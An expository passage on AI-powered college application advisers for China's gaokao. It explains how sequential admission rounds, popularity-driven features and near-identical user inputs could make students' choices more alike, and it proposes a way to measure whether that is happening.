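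Chen (2026), in *2026高考咨询Q&A丨考生最关心的100个问题集锦·榜首问答篇(下)*, explains that a student can list dozens of options, but in each round the admissions system sends the student's file to only one college. If that college rejects it, the student isn't considered for the next option and has to wait for a supplementary round or the next batch of admissions. A delegate that lists a programme whose requirements the student doesn't meet could therefore make the student lose every option below it in that round. Under deferred acceptance, a rejected student loses only the place in question.

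Colleges rank students mostly by a single score, which is close to the shared evaluation in Peng and Garg's model. Whether students still get places they want depends on how varied their lists are. Chen and colleagues found several features of Quark's earlier tool that could reduce that variety. The tool ranked programmes by how often users searched for them, marked popular ones with a flame, and showed which colleges had taken the most students with similar scores. Experts told the interviewers that such features steered families towards subjects like computer science. One parent reasoned that competition would be toughest in a field everyone rushed into.

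Many users also give the tool nearly the same information. In one example, around 800 students had a score of exactly 600. If the tool described a programme with 50 places as a good prospect for all of them and one in ten put it first, 80 students would compete for those places, not counting anyone with a higher score. The estimated chances are based on previous years' admissions, so they wouldn't account for the extra applicants the tool had attracted. Some families interviewed already distrusted the estimates because the popularity of subjects changes.

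There is also evidence that the tools don't all give the same answer. For *AI填高考志愿，靠谱吗？* (2025), Li, Zhou and Zhao posed as one candidate and asked several AI tools for recommendations. Only two of the nine colleges, which ranged from ambitious to safe, appeared in all the results. This makes a single national default list unlikely, but it was one case, and the journalists don't report whether each tool would have repeated its answer if asked again. Separate apps can also share a model. According to a summary published with Caixin's report, Baidu's 2026 assistant uses a DeepSeek model as well as Baidu's own.

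No published study appears to have measured whether these services have made students' lists more alike. A tester could invent 200 students with the same province and score but different interests, then ask each service and a group of experienced advisers to write a list for each student. If two students with unrelated interests shared many more programmes in a service's lists than in the advisers', the service would be narrowing their choices. The tester could then check provincial records to see whether applications had become more concentrated since the services spread, though changes in the job market would also affect those figures.
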